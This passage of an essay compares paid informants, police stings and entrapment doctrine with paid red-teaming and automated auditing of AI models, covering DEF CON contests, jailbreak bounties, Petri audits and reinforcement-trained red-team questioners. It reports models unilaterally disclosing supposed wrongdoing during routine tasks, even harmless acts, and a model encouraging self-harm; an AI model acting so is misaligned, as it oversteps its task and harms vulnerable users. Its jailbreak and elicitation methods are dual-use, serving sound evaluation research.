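Individual scandals cannot show how often rewards produce lies, because they include only the lies that somebody discovered. Clayton and Shoemaker's study systematically measures prosecutions and verdicts, but it cannot identify which convictions were false. Experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers know what really happened. However, the systematic review *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* covers only suspects' own confessions. It leaves out experiments in which one person reports another's guilt, which is closer to what an informant does. The evidence that rewards affect which cases reach court is therefore much better than the evidence on how often they produce lies.

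Fabrication was probably still easier here than in software. The curl team could test a reporter's demonstration by running it, but juries in the thief-takers' cases had no such test and relied largely on witnesses, many of whom would share the reward. Additional witnesses normally make an accusation more credible, but they add little if they all profit from a conviction. John Waller, who repeatedly accused innocent men of highway robbery between 1730 and 1732, worked alone. Juries acquitted several of his targets, and judges' doubts saved all but one of the few who were convicted. McDaniel's gang, by contrast, could supply a victim and supporting witnesses from among its own members.

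Secrecy makes checking harder. Fielding kept his Runners' names secret because the public hated thief-takers, and an undercover informant like Kelly can work only if his targets don't know who he is. But defendants cannot easily investigate an accuser whose past work is secret. An informant whose earlier accusations collapsed may also be able to start again in a court that knows nothing of them.

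If lies are hard to detect, the penalty for an exposed lie has to be large to deter lying. Under Polinsky and Shavell's condition for deterring framing, a £40 reward and a one-in-ten chance of exposure would require a penalty worth at least £360, or what an artisan family spent in nine years. A death sentence would have been enough, but after the McDaniel case, other thief-takers had reason to doubt that a court would carry one out.

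### Crimes that nobody reports

The case for paying informants is strongest when a crime has no victim to complain. A robbery victim can report the robbery, but the buyer and seller in an illegal drug or liquor sale both want the deal, so the police may hear of it only from someone on the inside. The Fifth Circuit added that undercover work is often dangerous and that few people would do it without substantial pay.

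England's attempts to control gin sales give this argument some support. According to London Lives, a 1751 law against unlicensed sellers gave informers no significant reward and led to few prosecutions. But a 1736 law that paid informers well was almost totally ineffective because of popular resistance to them, according to the same source.

An illegal sale can also be easier to verify than a robbery, because the police can arrange to be there. The investigator in Williamson's case supplied the $716 for the whiskey and watched Moye hand it over, which is probably why the government could win the retrial without Moye's testimony. Officers who watch a sale do not have to take a paid informant's word that it happened, but they may still have to rely on the informant for what was said beforehand. If they see only the sale, a reluctant seller who gave in after weeks of pressure will look much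 like a willing one.

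## How courts separate detection from entrapment

In a sting, the police encourage a crime to catch whoever commits it. An officer might offer to buy drugs, hand a politician a bribe or leave a car unlocked with the key in the ignition. *Sting Operations, Undercover Agents, and Entrapment* (Hay, 2005) points out that the police can usually record the offence, which leaves the question of whether it would have happened without them. A defendant who pleads entrapment argues that it would not have, and that the police, as overseers, provoked the failure they then reported.

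### The mailings to Keith Jacobson

The US Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) concerned Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer who ordered two magazines from a California bookshop in February 1984. The magazines contained photographs of nude boys, though he testified that he had expected pictures of adults. Receiving the magazines was legal at the time, but that May a new law made it a crime to receive sexually explicit images of children by post. The same month, postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the shop's mailing list.

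From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson under the names of five invented organisations and an invented pen pal. The first letter invited him to join a society that claimed to defend people's right to read what they liked, and he later filled in its questionnaire about sexual tastes. His answers showed some interest in material about preteens, but he also indicated that he opposed paedophilia. Another organisation claimed that it lobbied against laws on sexual activity and planned to fund this work through a sales catalogue. The pen pal, a postal inspector, echoed whatever interests Jacobson expressed. Jacobson told him that he liked men in their late teens and early twenties, and stopped writing after two letters.

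In the spring of 1987, after 26 months of this, both agencies offered Jacobson illegal material. He ordered from the customs service's brochure, but nothing arrived. The postal service, posing as a foreign trading company, sent a letter denouncing "international censorship" and promising that customs officers could not open its parcels. Jacobson asked for the catalogue and ordered a magazine, and officers arrested him after delivering a copy. When they searched his house, they found the two magazines from 1984 and the government's mailings, but no other sign that he collected such material.

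A jury convicted Jacobson, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The majority accepted that he was willing to break the law by May 1987. However, the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had been willing before the government first approached him, and the majority thought no rational jury could have found this proved. His 1984 purchase proved little because it was legal, and most people obey laws they disagree with. His answers to the questionnaires revealed his tastes, but not a readiness to commit a crime. The mailings had also given him a new motive by presenting the purchase as a stand against censorship. The majority thought an entrapment defence would probably not have reached the jury if agents had simply offered him the material at the outset and he had promptly ordered it.

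Justice O'Connor, dissenting, replied that agents had given Jacobson only two chances to buy illegal material and he had taken both. Nobody had begged or threatened him, and he could have thrown the letters away. She argued that courts should assess a defendant's willingness when agents first suggest a crime. If courts went back to the first contact, she said, every defendant would claim that something the agents said earlier had planted the idea. An official who took a bribe, for example, could blame the agent's enticing description of the money. She also worried that lower courts would start to require the police to have evidence against suspects before contacting them.

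O'Connor's rule would let agents spend two years trying to influence someone, make a modest offer and treat a quick acceptance as proof that the person was willing all along. But police often run a sting because they have little earlier evidence, which makes the majority's rule hard to meet.

### Was the defendant already willing?

Federal courts and most states use the test the Supreme Court applied to Jacobson. Lawyers call it the subjective test because it concerns the defendant's state of mind. McAdams (2005), in *The Political Economy of Entrapment*, traces it to *Sorrells v. United States*, a 1932 Prohibition case. An agent posing as a tourist told Sorrells they had served in the same military unit in the First World War and repeatedly asked him for liquor. Sorrells refused at first but eventually fetched some. The Supreme Court ruled that the jury should have been allowed to consider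 entrapment.

In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informant met Sherman at a clinic that was treating him for addiction. The informant faked withdrawal symptoms and begged for drugs until Sherman gave in. Sherman charged only what the drugs had cost him, and police found none in his apartment. This time the Court itself found that the government had entrapped him.

The subjective test has two parts, inducement and predisposition. Inducement means more than offering an opportunity. An agent might apply excessive pressure or appeal to a noncriminal motive, such as pity for a sick friend. Predisposition means that the defendant was ready and willing to commit the crime anyway. Once inducement is established, federal prosecutors must prove predisposition beyond reasonable doubt. They can point to the defendant's lack of reluctance, and to earlier offences or a bad reputation, which juries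 in ordinary trials seldom hear about.

One objection to the predisposition test is that predisposition depends on the offer. Allen et al. (1999) argue that virtually anyone will break the law if the potential benefit is large enough compared with the potential harm. If so, it makes no sense to call someone predisposed to sell drugs without saying at what price or under what pressure. The test also doesn't protect people whom a court considers predisposed, however hard the police push them.

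Courts can ask whether the defendant would have accepted the kind of offer that real criminals make. Some also ask whether a real criminal would have made the defendant any offer. In *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994), a federal appeals court found that two men had been entrapped into money laundering. They had shown no reluctance, but they were so plainly incapable of laundering money that a real criminal was unlikely to have approached them. McAdams (2007) notes that another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected this requirement and thought it would cause particular trouble in bribery cases.

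A more practical weakness is that the evidence of predisposition may come from the informant. Amy Lively, a 21-year-old with no criminal record, had recently attempted suicide when she met Koby Desai, a police informant, at a meeting for recovering addicts. She moved into his apartment, and he asked her to sell cocaine to a friend, who was one of his supervising officers. Lively said that Desai had pestered her every day for two weeks, whereas Desai said that the sale was her idea. The jury rejected her entrapment defence, and Washington's highest court upheld that part of the verdict, although the trial judge had called Desai "a clever, deceitful person". The higher court overturned her conviction because the operation had violated her right to due process. McAdams compares a defendant's chance of winning on that ground to the chance of winning the lottery.

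### Would the bait tempt an ordinary person?

Lively would probably have won under the objective test, in which courts look at what the police did and ignore the defendant's character. Under the version in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal laws, entrapment occurs when an agent's methods of persuasion create "a substantial risk" that people who were not ready to commit the offence will commit it. About a dozen states used an objective test in 2005, and in many of their cases a judge decided whether there was entrapment instead of a jury.

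English courts also focus on police conduct. A judge can halt a prosecution based on entrapment as an abuse of the court's process, although entrapment is not a defence to the charge. The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Looseley* (2001). According to the Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers*, the police generally act properly if they only present "an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime" and behave as others might be expected to in the circumstances. The case summary *Police Entrapment is no defence to Criminal Act* explains that an entrapped defendant goes free because the police behaved improperly, not because the defendant is less to blame. Judges also consider whether officers had reasonable grounds for suspicion and whether anyone authorised and supervised the operation.

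The Lords decided two cases together. They dismissed the appeal of Looseley, who had supplied heroin to an undercover officer. In the other case, officers had supplied a man with cheap contraband cigarettes while pressing him to find them heroin. The Lords thought the trial judge had been entitled to stop that prosecution, because real drug buyers do not usually use cheap cigarettes to persuade a reluctant supplier.

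The English approach had to be consistent with the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998). Two plain-clothes officers had been pressing a suspected small-time dealer to find them several kilograms of hashish. When he couldn't, they asked for heroin, and he named Francisco Teixeira de Castro, a textile worker who had no criminal record and was unknown to the officers. They went to his home around midnight and offered him 200,000 escudos for 20 grams. He bought the heroin from someone else for more than 100,000 escudos and brought it to them. His profit would have been less than two months' wages. The Portuguese courts sentenced him to six years in prison.

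The European Court ruled by eight votes to one that Teixeira de Castro had not received a fair trial. No judge had supervised the operation, and the police had no good reason to suspect him of dealing. He had no drugs at home, and nothing suggested that he obtained more than the officers wanted. The court concluded that the officers had incited the crime rather than investigating him "in an essentially passive manner". Judge Butkevych, dissenting, thought it decisive that Teixeira de Castro knew he was breaking the law, whoever the buyers were.

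He might well have lost in the United States. Under the subjective test, prosecutors could have cited his quick agreement, and under the objective test they could have described the offer as an ordinary drug purchase. The European Court gave more weight to the lack of prior suspicion and supervision. Its word "passive" is awkward because an officer who asks for heroin is not passive, and few drug stings could work without someone asking. The English idea of an unexceptional opportunity gives police a clearer limit. The European Court has kept its wording and applied it again in *Sepil v Turkey* in 2013. According to *Tatprovokation*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has reached significantly different results from the European Court.

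The objective test can free an experienced criminal because the police used bait that might have tempted somebody else. Hay's example is a sting in which one agent supplies a target with drugs and another persuades the target to sell them. Some courts acquit everyone caught this way, however strong the other evidence of dealing. The test also allows a desperate or lonely person to be convicted after giving in to pressure that an average person would have resisted.

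The first complaint has a good reply. A trap that catches innocent people as easily as drug dealers provides no evidence that the person caught is a dealer. Limiting police to ordinary offers also hinders them little, since an experienced dealer will probably accept one. The second complaint is harder to answer, unless courts consider how a tactic would affect someone in the defendant's situation.

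Criminals can also exploit clear limits on the police. Hay describes police guidelines that once barred undercover officers from proposing a deal. Experienced criminals learned to wait for the other person to propose it, since an officer could not. This is a problem for Hodgen (2022), who argues that both tests fail and that legislatures should give people statutory rights against certain police behaviour. A law that bans particular tactics would be easier for police to follow than a test of predisposition, but dealers could also use it to identify officers. A ban is still worthwhile for tactics as harmful as threatening a target's child.

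### What a sting achieves

Economists start from the purpose of punishment. As McAdams summarises the argument, a sting is useful when it catches people who would commit such crimes anyway, because convicting them prevents other offences. Convicting someone who would never have offended without the police prevents no future crimes. Suppose a sting offers 100 people ten times the usual inducement and 20 commit the crime, but only 2 of those 20 would have done so for the usual inducement.

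| | Ordinary inducement | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, would have offended anyway | 2 | 2 |
| Caught, would not have offended | 0 | 18 |
| Share of arrests that detect an existing offender | 100% | 10% |
| Overseer's pay at $1,000 per arrest | $2,000 | $20,000 |

The larger inducement leads 18 more people to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed, and an overseer paid per arrest earns ten times as much. All 20 people committed the crime, so the overseer's precision is 100% in both columns. The principal can detect the provocation only by finding out how the overseer obtained its findings.

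Hay treats a sting as a diagnostic test and gives a formula for how much a court can learn from it:

odds that the person is a criminal = background odds × diagnosticity.

The background odds come from everything except the target's response to the sting. Diagnosticity is the chance that a criminal accepts the inducement divided by the chance that anyone else does. In the example, the background odds are 2 to 98. The larger inducement catches both criminals and 18 of the other 98 people (about 18%), so its diagnosticity is about 5.4. Multiplying the background odds by the diagnosticity gives odds of 1 to 9, which matches the 10% in the table.

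Prior suspicion makes a large difference. If other evidence had put the odds that a target was a criminal at 2 to 1, taking the same bait would raise them to about 11 to 1, a 92% probability. This supports the European and English courts' concern with whether the police had grounds for suspicion. Approaching people at random gives poor results even with better bait, because criminals are rare, as are other kinds of failure.

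McAdams explains why convicting the extra 18 would generally not deter real criminals. Suppose the police catch ten of 100 active offenders a year by ordinary means, and stings catch three more, along with three people who would never otherwise have offended. An active offender's risk of arrest rises from 10% to 13%, whether or not the courts punish the other three. Convicting those three could add to deterrence only if active offenders mistook them for people like themselves, or briefly if it publicised a new kind of sting.

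Stings can also cause crimes outside police control. Hay cites evidence from one operation in which officers posed as buyers of stolen goods and seem to have encouraged more thefts.

### People who might have offended

McAdams argues that the division between existing offenders and everyone else is too simple. Many people, whom McAdams calls probabilistic offenders, would break the law only if they met a rare opportunity, such as finding the access codes to their employer's bank account. Convicting them prevents some crime, in proportion to the chance that they would have met such an opportunity.

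In the example, suppose that each of the 18 extra people had a 1% chance of someday receiving the larger offer from a real criminal. Convicting all of them would prevent 0.18 crimes on average, so the police would need about 100 convictions to prevent one crime. If the chance were 50%, convicting the 18 would prevent nine crimes, and the larger inducement might be worthwhile. Its value therefore depends on how often people would be offered it in real life, which courts and police can seldom measure.

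McAdams concludes that this kind of economic reasoning justifies only a very narrow entrapment defence, for people who gave in to temptations that never occur outside stings. That defence would not have protected Sorrells, Sherman or Jacobson, since real people ask old comrades for favours and real sellers complain about censorship.

Deterrence can also give the police a reason to imitate the tempting offers that real criminals make. Stings, like inspections, deter people only if they are frequent enough. Hay adds that stings must also resemble real offers, including the attractive ones, or criminals will learn which offers are safe. Making stings attractive conflicts with using them to identify criminals, because attractive offers also catch more people who would otherwise have obeyed the law. But deterrence does not justify offers far better than any real one, because experienced criminals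 are likely to suspect a trap, leaving mostly naive people to accept.

### How the tests affect the overseer's incentives

McAdams doubts that a police force would weigh all this for itself, because departments judge detectives largely by their arrests. A detective who has spent a month gaining a target's trust and is then refused will often find it easier to improve the offer than to start again with someone else. Informants who earn money or leniency for arrests have no reason to care whether the target would otherwise have offended. Hay adds that courts generally throw out convictions when informants work for contingent fees, although the Fifth Circuit came to allow such fees.

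An entrapment defence can change these incentives if the overseer's reward depends on convictions. Suppose an informant in the example receives $1,000 per conviction and can choose the inducement. Under an objective test, a judge who considers the larger inducement excessive will reject all 20 cases, and the informant will earn nothing. The informant therefore has a reason to use the ordinary inducement, which earns $2,000.

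If juries apply a subjective test perfectly, they convict only the two people who were already willing, so the informant still earns $2,000 with the larger inducement and loses nothing by offering it. If juries mistakenly convict half of the other 18, the informant earns $11,000.

The objective test gives the overseer a stronger reason to avoid provocation, but it releases two real offenders whenever the overseer goes too far. The subjective test keeps those two convictions but relies on juries to work out what someone would have done if the police had stayed away. Neither test discourages provocation by an informant who is paid per arrest and keeps the money after an acquittal.

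### Plots that the government supplied

Hemant Lakhani, a 69-year-old British businessman who had mostly sold clothing, agreed to sell missiles to an undercover agent posing as a terrorist. As McAdams recounts, Lakhani spent a year failing to find any, and the FBI then arranged for undercover Russian agents to sell him one. The prosecutor who won the case admitted he did not know whether Lakhani could ever have bought missiles by himself. Lakhani received a 47-year sentence in 2005.

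In the Newburgh Four case, a paid FBI informant named Shahed Hussain supplied both the plan and the means. He posed as a rich agent of a Pakistani terrorist group and befriended James Cromitie in Newburgh, New York. Hussain proposed attacks and at one point told Cromitie that he could make $250,000. Cromitie avoided him for several weeks but returned after losing his job, and recruited three other men. In May 2009 they placed what they thought were bombs outside synagogues in the Bronx, and also planned to fire missiles at military aircraft. The FBI had provided the weapons, none of which worked.

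The government argued that it had exposed dangerous men before a real terrorist could recruit them. Cromitie had talked about violence against Americans and Jews early on, and all four men took part in what they believed was a bombing. The jury rejected their entrapment defence, and each received 25 years. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2013, although one of its three judges thought Cromitie had been entrapped. The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, criticised the government's role when she sentenced the men. In 2023 she ordered the early release of Cromitie's three co-defendants, writing that the real lead conspirator was the United States. She ordered Cromitie's release the following year.

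The government's argument is stronger for terrorism than for selling a little cocaine, because even a small chance of a mass killing is worth preventing. But the sting was good evidence of that chance only if someone else was likely to offer four poor men from Newburgh a plan, a large sum of money, bombs and a missile. If not, Cromitie's hateful talk might have justified watching him, but his acceptance of Hussain's offer was weak evidence of what he would have done without it.

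## Paying people for each failure they find in an AI model

Someone paid to find failures in an AI model usually writes the request that produces the failure, much as an undercover officer proposes a drug sale. Whoever judges the result has to consider what both the tester and the model did. Some early projects made judging simpler by using tasks with a right answer.

### Paying crowdworkers to fool a model

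Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave crowdworkers a short passage and one of three labels: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The worker had to write a statement that fitted the label but that a language model would label differently. Workers could keep trying until the model got one wrong, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in the later two. They earned a standard rate, plus a bonus for each statement the model mislabelled if other people confirmed that it fitted the assigned label.

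Two people checked each statement that seemed to have fooled the model, and a third broke ties. These checks mattered because a model's answer can differ from a worker's when the worker is wrong.

| Round | Claimed errors, share of all statements | Verified errors, share of all statements | Failed the check, share of all statements | Share of claims verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 11.4% | 62% |
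| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 49% |
| All | 18.5% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 51% |

The check removed about half of the claimed errors. Sometimes two checkers agreed on a different label and overruled the worker, and sometimes the checkers could not agree.

Ordinary slips and ambiguity, rather than dishonesty, could account for most of the false claims. In SNLI, an older dataset whose writers were not trying to fool a model, checkers still disagreed with about 14% of the writers' labels. But the workers also had a reason to be careless, because a mislabelled statement ended the job early and apparently still earned them the standard rate, though not the bonus.

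As the models improved, the share of claims that survived the check fell from 62% to 49%. Workers made no more mistakes than before, but the models' errors had become rarer, so mistaken claims made up a larger share of the total. The check worked well, and when an expert later examined 500 verified statements from each round, only 3% to 4% looked ambiguous or debatable.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put the cost of writing and checking each of these statements at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two older datasets. Their platform extended the method to four tasks, and people checked every example that fooled a model. It left out tasks where a model writes free text, because no answer key can show that the model was wrong. As one solution, they suggested asking the person who wrote the prompt whether the response was good enough. A person who earned a bonus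 for each failure would then be deciding their own pay.

### Points for set challenges at DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, testers at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, had to judge free text from chat models. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make eight models fail in 21 set challenges. According to Michigan Public (2023), they earned, for example, 20 points for drawing out false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for drawing out bias against a group of people. The top three each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

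The organisers' summary, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, counts 6,384 submissions, of which judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gives a success rate of 15.5%, which is accepted submissions as a share of all 17,469 conversations, most of which nobody submitted. Judges accepted 58 of the three winners' 72 submissions, or 81%, so the winners did not win by sending the judges many invalid submissions.

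Several challenges required failures that other people could verify. A false claim about the economy or the law had to be one that a judge could check on Wikipedia, and a contradiction had to be obvious to an independent third party. Judges accepted 76% of submissions showing faulty maths and 45% of those showing legal misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Sums are easy to check, but this only partly explains the gap, because the models of the time were also bad at them.

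For other challenges, the grade depended on the judge. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser describes a trial run in which one person could do the triage but final grades needed more than one. The organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several of the submissions. AI Village, the volunteer group that hosted the event, later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 contest, which awarded points, had not led to the discovery of unknown flaws.

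### Cash for flaws at DEF CON 2024

The following year the organisers offered cash and let people search freely for flaws in a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. To establish a flaw, testers had to show that the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, was wrong or left out something important. According to OLMo's card, for instance, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

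The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the tester had shown one example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic problem. If a model card gives a refusal rate of 95% for toxic questions, a single bad answer is consistent with it, because the model is expected to answer one in twenty. Paying for single failures would have rewarded guessing. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that even if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only 100 guesses on average to find a failure.

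Testers used to ordinary security work, where one working demonstration is enough, found this frustrating. After half a day the judges raised the main award from $50 to $500 and added a $50 award for an interesting single prompt. They went back over all the earlier reports and paid more than twenty bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, which are requests that get round a model's safeguards. But testers could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying the smaller award for them, which annoyed some of the same testers.

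McGregor and colleagues still thought the $50 awards were worthwhile because they kept beginners going. Their example is a security engineer, evidently Dustin Farley, who complained about both decisions and went on to win $2,350. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley advises future testers to "submit everything" that looks unusual and that they can reproduce, because "at worst, the judges will say no." This is sound advice when a rejected report carries no penalty. Farley also says that the judges repeatedly asked for more data, and that they sent back one report even after Farley had run 20 prompts 25 times each for it.

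The winner of the prize for best single report recalls a similar experience in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*: submitting eight prompts with success rates and being told to provide 20. The report showed that OLMo gave legal advice, some of it invented, a use that its model card neither included nor ruled out. The Allen Institute then added a warning to the card. This finding covers a whole class of uses, so it is worth far more than ten single bad answers, which would have earned the same $500.

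Some testers misrepresented their results. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data, and McGregor and colleagues write that a commercial programme would have barred the people responsible. The judges could catch these reports because the platform had recorded every prompt and response, including those where the model behaved well.

Larger cash contests followed. In spring 2025 Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, and the UK's AI Security Institute offered $171,800 in prizes for making 22 AI agents carry out any of 44 specified harmful behaviours. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, or about once in 29 tries. The leaderboard counted only unique successes, so nobody could move up by repeating the same success. The top five contestants tied at 924 and were ranked by speed.

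### What AI developers pay for

A developer's bounty stays open, unlike a contest, which ends after a few days or weeks and has a fixed prize fund. Google began paying for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, report that Google received over 140 reports in the first year and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate in Google's other bounties.

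Google did not pay for jailbreaks, for three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it, so its harm to others is hard to assess. Reviewers cannot easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so the payments might never end, whereas a software company can hope that each bug it pays for leaves fewer to find. Google planned instead to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which avoids tying pay to the number they find.

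The exclusion has since changed slightly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's AI bounty covered three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent content violations to other channels. So a person who gets a Google model to write something it should have refused can report it, but generally won't be paid. OpenAI also has a form for reporting harmful content that is separate from its bounty for vulnerabilities, though *FLARE-AI* found that the two could overlap.

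Other companies set similar limits on which reports they accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. More than a third had no way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies dealt with particular kinds of AI failure, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, and 71% accepted prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hostile instructions. Only 45% accepted harmful output, 27% jailbreaks and 17% hallucinations.

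Excluding the failures that are hardest to judge protects a bounty from many doubtful claims. But Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving AI vendors and found that most incidents concerned content safety. Bounties that exclude content safety therefore direct paid effort away from many of the failures the public encounters.

### Why model failures are hard to judge

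A reviewer can usually confirm a software bug by running the demonstration once, but a language model may answer the same request differently each time. Its behaviour can also change with the version, the developer's hidden instructions and later training. Brown and Jaycox write that even a clear report with a video was sometimes not enough for Google to reproduce a problem. When reviewers could not reproduce it, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the failure occurred once in a hundred tries.

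Suppose a failure occurs once in a hundred tries. A reviewer who repeats the request ten times has a 90% chance of never seeing it and might reject a true report. The reviewer would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. The reviewer can avoid much of this work by requiring the tester to submit repeated runs, along with the exact model, version and means of access. Most of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues studied asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

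Testers can also use repeated runs to support a statistical claim. If OLMo refused exactly 95% of toxic questions, a tester who asked 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, but only about a 0.3% chance of getting five or more. Five answers would be good evidence that the card was wrong, unless the tester had run many batches and reported only the worst, since about one batch in 400 would be that bad by luck. A complete log like the one at DEF CON exposes this trick, but only if the tester cannot run the model elsewhere first.

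Testers can also mislead by choosing which questions to ask. The prize-winner at DEF CON wondered whether a 90% refusal rate for toxic questions about left-handed people should count against a model card that listed an overall rate of 95%. Someone who tries enough groups will find one with a low rate. The guidance for judges in AI Village's *Rubric* therefore included the question of how testers had sampled their data. A stricter programme could require testers to repeat the test on new questions.

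Someone still has to decide whether each answer is bad. McGregor and colleagues found that some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and that what is illegal or taboo in one country may be celebrated in another. They thought the most useful improvement would be to let testers label each output themselves. But testers gain by calling an answer harmful, so their labels are weak evidence, and independent raters should check at least a sample without knowing what the tester claimed. Raters cannot make up for a vague policy. If a developer has never said whether its model should give legal advice, five raters agreeing that it gave some doesn't establish that the model has a flaw.

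The reviewer must also work out which part of the system failed. At DEF CON, the organisers had set up OLMo's safety filter more permissively than the judges expected, and many reports reflected that setup rather than a weakness in the model.

Finally, the tester may have caused the failure. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers of the 2023 event found the most successful approaches hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. They concluded that innocent users can also lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. So a failure that a tester caused may also occur in normal use, but the tester's success does not show how often.

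How much a tester's pressure undermines a finding depends on the claim being tested. If a developer says its safeguards will stop malicious users, a tester is entitled to push as hard as those users would. If the claim is that a model is biased towards ordinary customers, heavy pressure makes the result nearly worthless, as an extravagant offer does in a police sting. One of Farley's findings led to a good change in OLMo's card, which gives the normal refusal rate for malicious requests, 90%, next to the rate under Farley's manipulation, 66% to 72%. Readers can see that the manipulation worked, but that the model still refused about two thirds of the time.

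## AI auditors that search for misbehaviour

In an automated audit, AI models write the prompts for the chat model being tested and read its answers, which a human tester would otherwise have to do. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used tool for these audits, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

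### How an automated audit works

An audit with Petri has four steps.

1. A researcher writes a seed, which is a short description of a situation and often of a behaviour to look for.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scene. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user, invents software tools and makes up whatever those tools return.
3. The target model replies and acts, for instance by sending an email that goes nowhere.
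4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on scales such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers then read the most worrying transcripts.

The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else, or write the beginning of the target's reply. Both can distort the result. An auditor that rewinds after each harmless answer may end up with a transcript that shows only the attempt that worked. If the auditor starts a reply with a plan to cheat, the target may carry on with it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, describes a switch that turns rewinding off.

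Petri's auditor is usually a general-purpose model that follows instructions and isn't rewarded for finding failures. But researchers often want it to draw out a particular behaviour, and they revise seed instructions that fail to do so. An audit can therefore put pressure on the target even without such a reward.

In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some seeds placed the target in a fictional organisation, gave it a routine task such as summarising documents, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Several models tried to disclose the wrongdoing on their own initiative, some even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

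Anthropic then removed parts of the scene one at a time. Taking out the instructions that encouraged the target to act independently usually made the most difference. Without them, GPT-5's average whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's score in the original scene therefore depended heavily on what the auditor had told it about its role.

### Auditors that learn from their scores

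An auditor trained by reinforcement learning has a much more direct incentive, because its reward rises with the failures it produces. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version built at DeepMind. One language model wrote opening questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability r that each answer was offensive. Before reinforcement learning, the questioner wrote half a million questions, and the classifier labelled 3.7% of the answers offensive.

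Training then rewarded the questioner by

−log(1 − r).

The questioner's reward was about 0.7 for an answer that the classifier rated 50% likely to be offensive, and 4.6 for one it rated 99% likely. Perez and colleagues also penalised the questioner for drifting away from its earlier way of writing, to stop it from repeating a single successful question. With the weakest penalty they tested, more than 40% of the answers were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

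The answers to those questions may well have been offensive, but thousands of them amount to roughly one discovery. Unlike a bug bounty, this reward counted every repeat. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied as those of paid human testers and drew about as many offensive answers. The trained questioners were also less openly provocative, in that at most 19% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the human testers' questions.

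Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, has trained more recent auditors that it calls investigator agents. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that each agent receives a rubric defining a behaviour and learns to write prompts that produce it. If the behaviour is very rare, almost every attempt scores zero and the agent learns nothing. Transluce therefore uses sample replies from a second model to calculate a minimum for how strongly a prompt favours the behaviour, which gives the agent partial credit for getting closer. One agent wrote a message in the voice of an anxious, depressed user that led a Qwen model to encourage self-harm.

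Researchers have tried several ways to stop such agents from producing gibberish or endless variations on one trick. Transluce trains its agents to write realistic prompts in natural language, according to its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Li's *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes a training method that pushes each round to find prompts that earlier rounds missed. A method Anthropic calls abstractive red-teaming searches for categories of ordinary questions that often elicit misbehaviour, because a single odd prompt is unlikely to turn up in real use.

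The developers OpenAI and Anthropic helped Transluce with a 2026 study of how chatbots respond to users in a mental health crisis. They scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more lifelike, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

A prompt can sound natural even if hardly anyone would write it. Schwettmann acknowledges that investigator agents find situations in which a model fails but don't show how often those situations arise.

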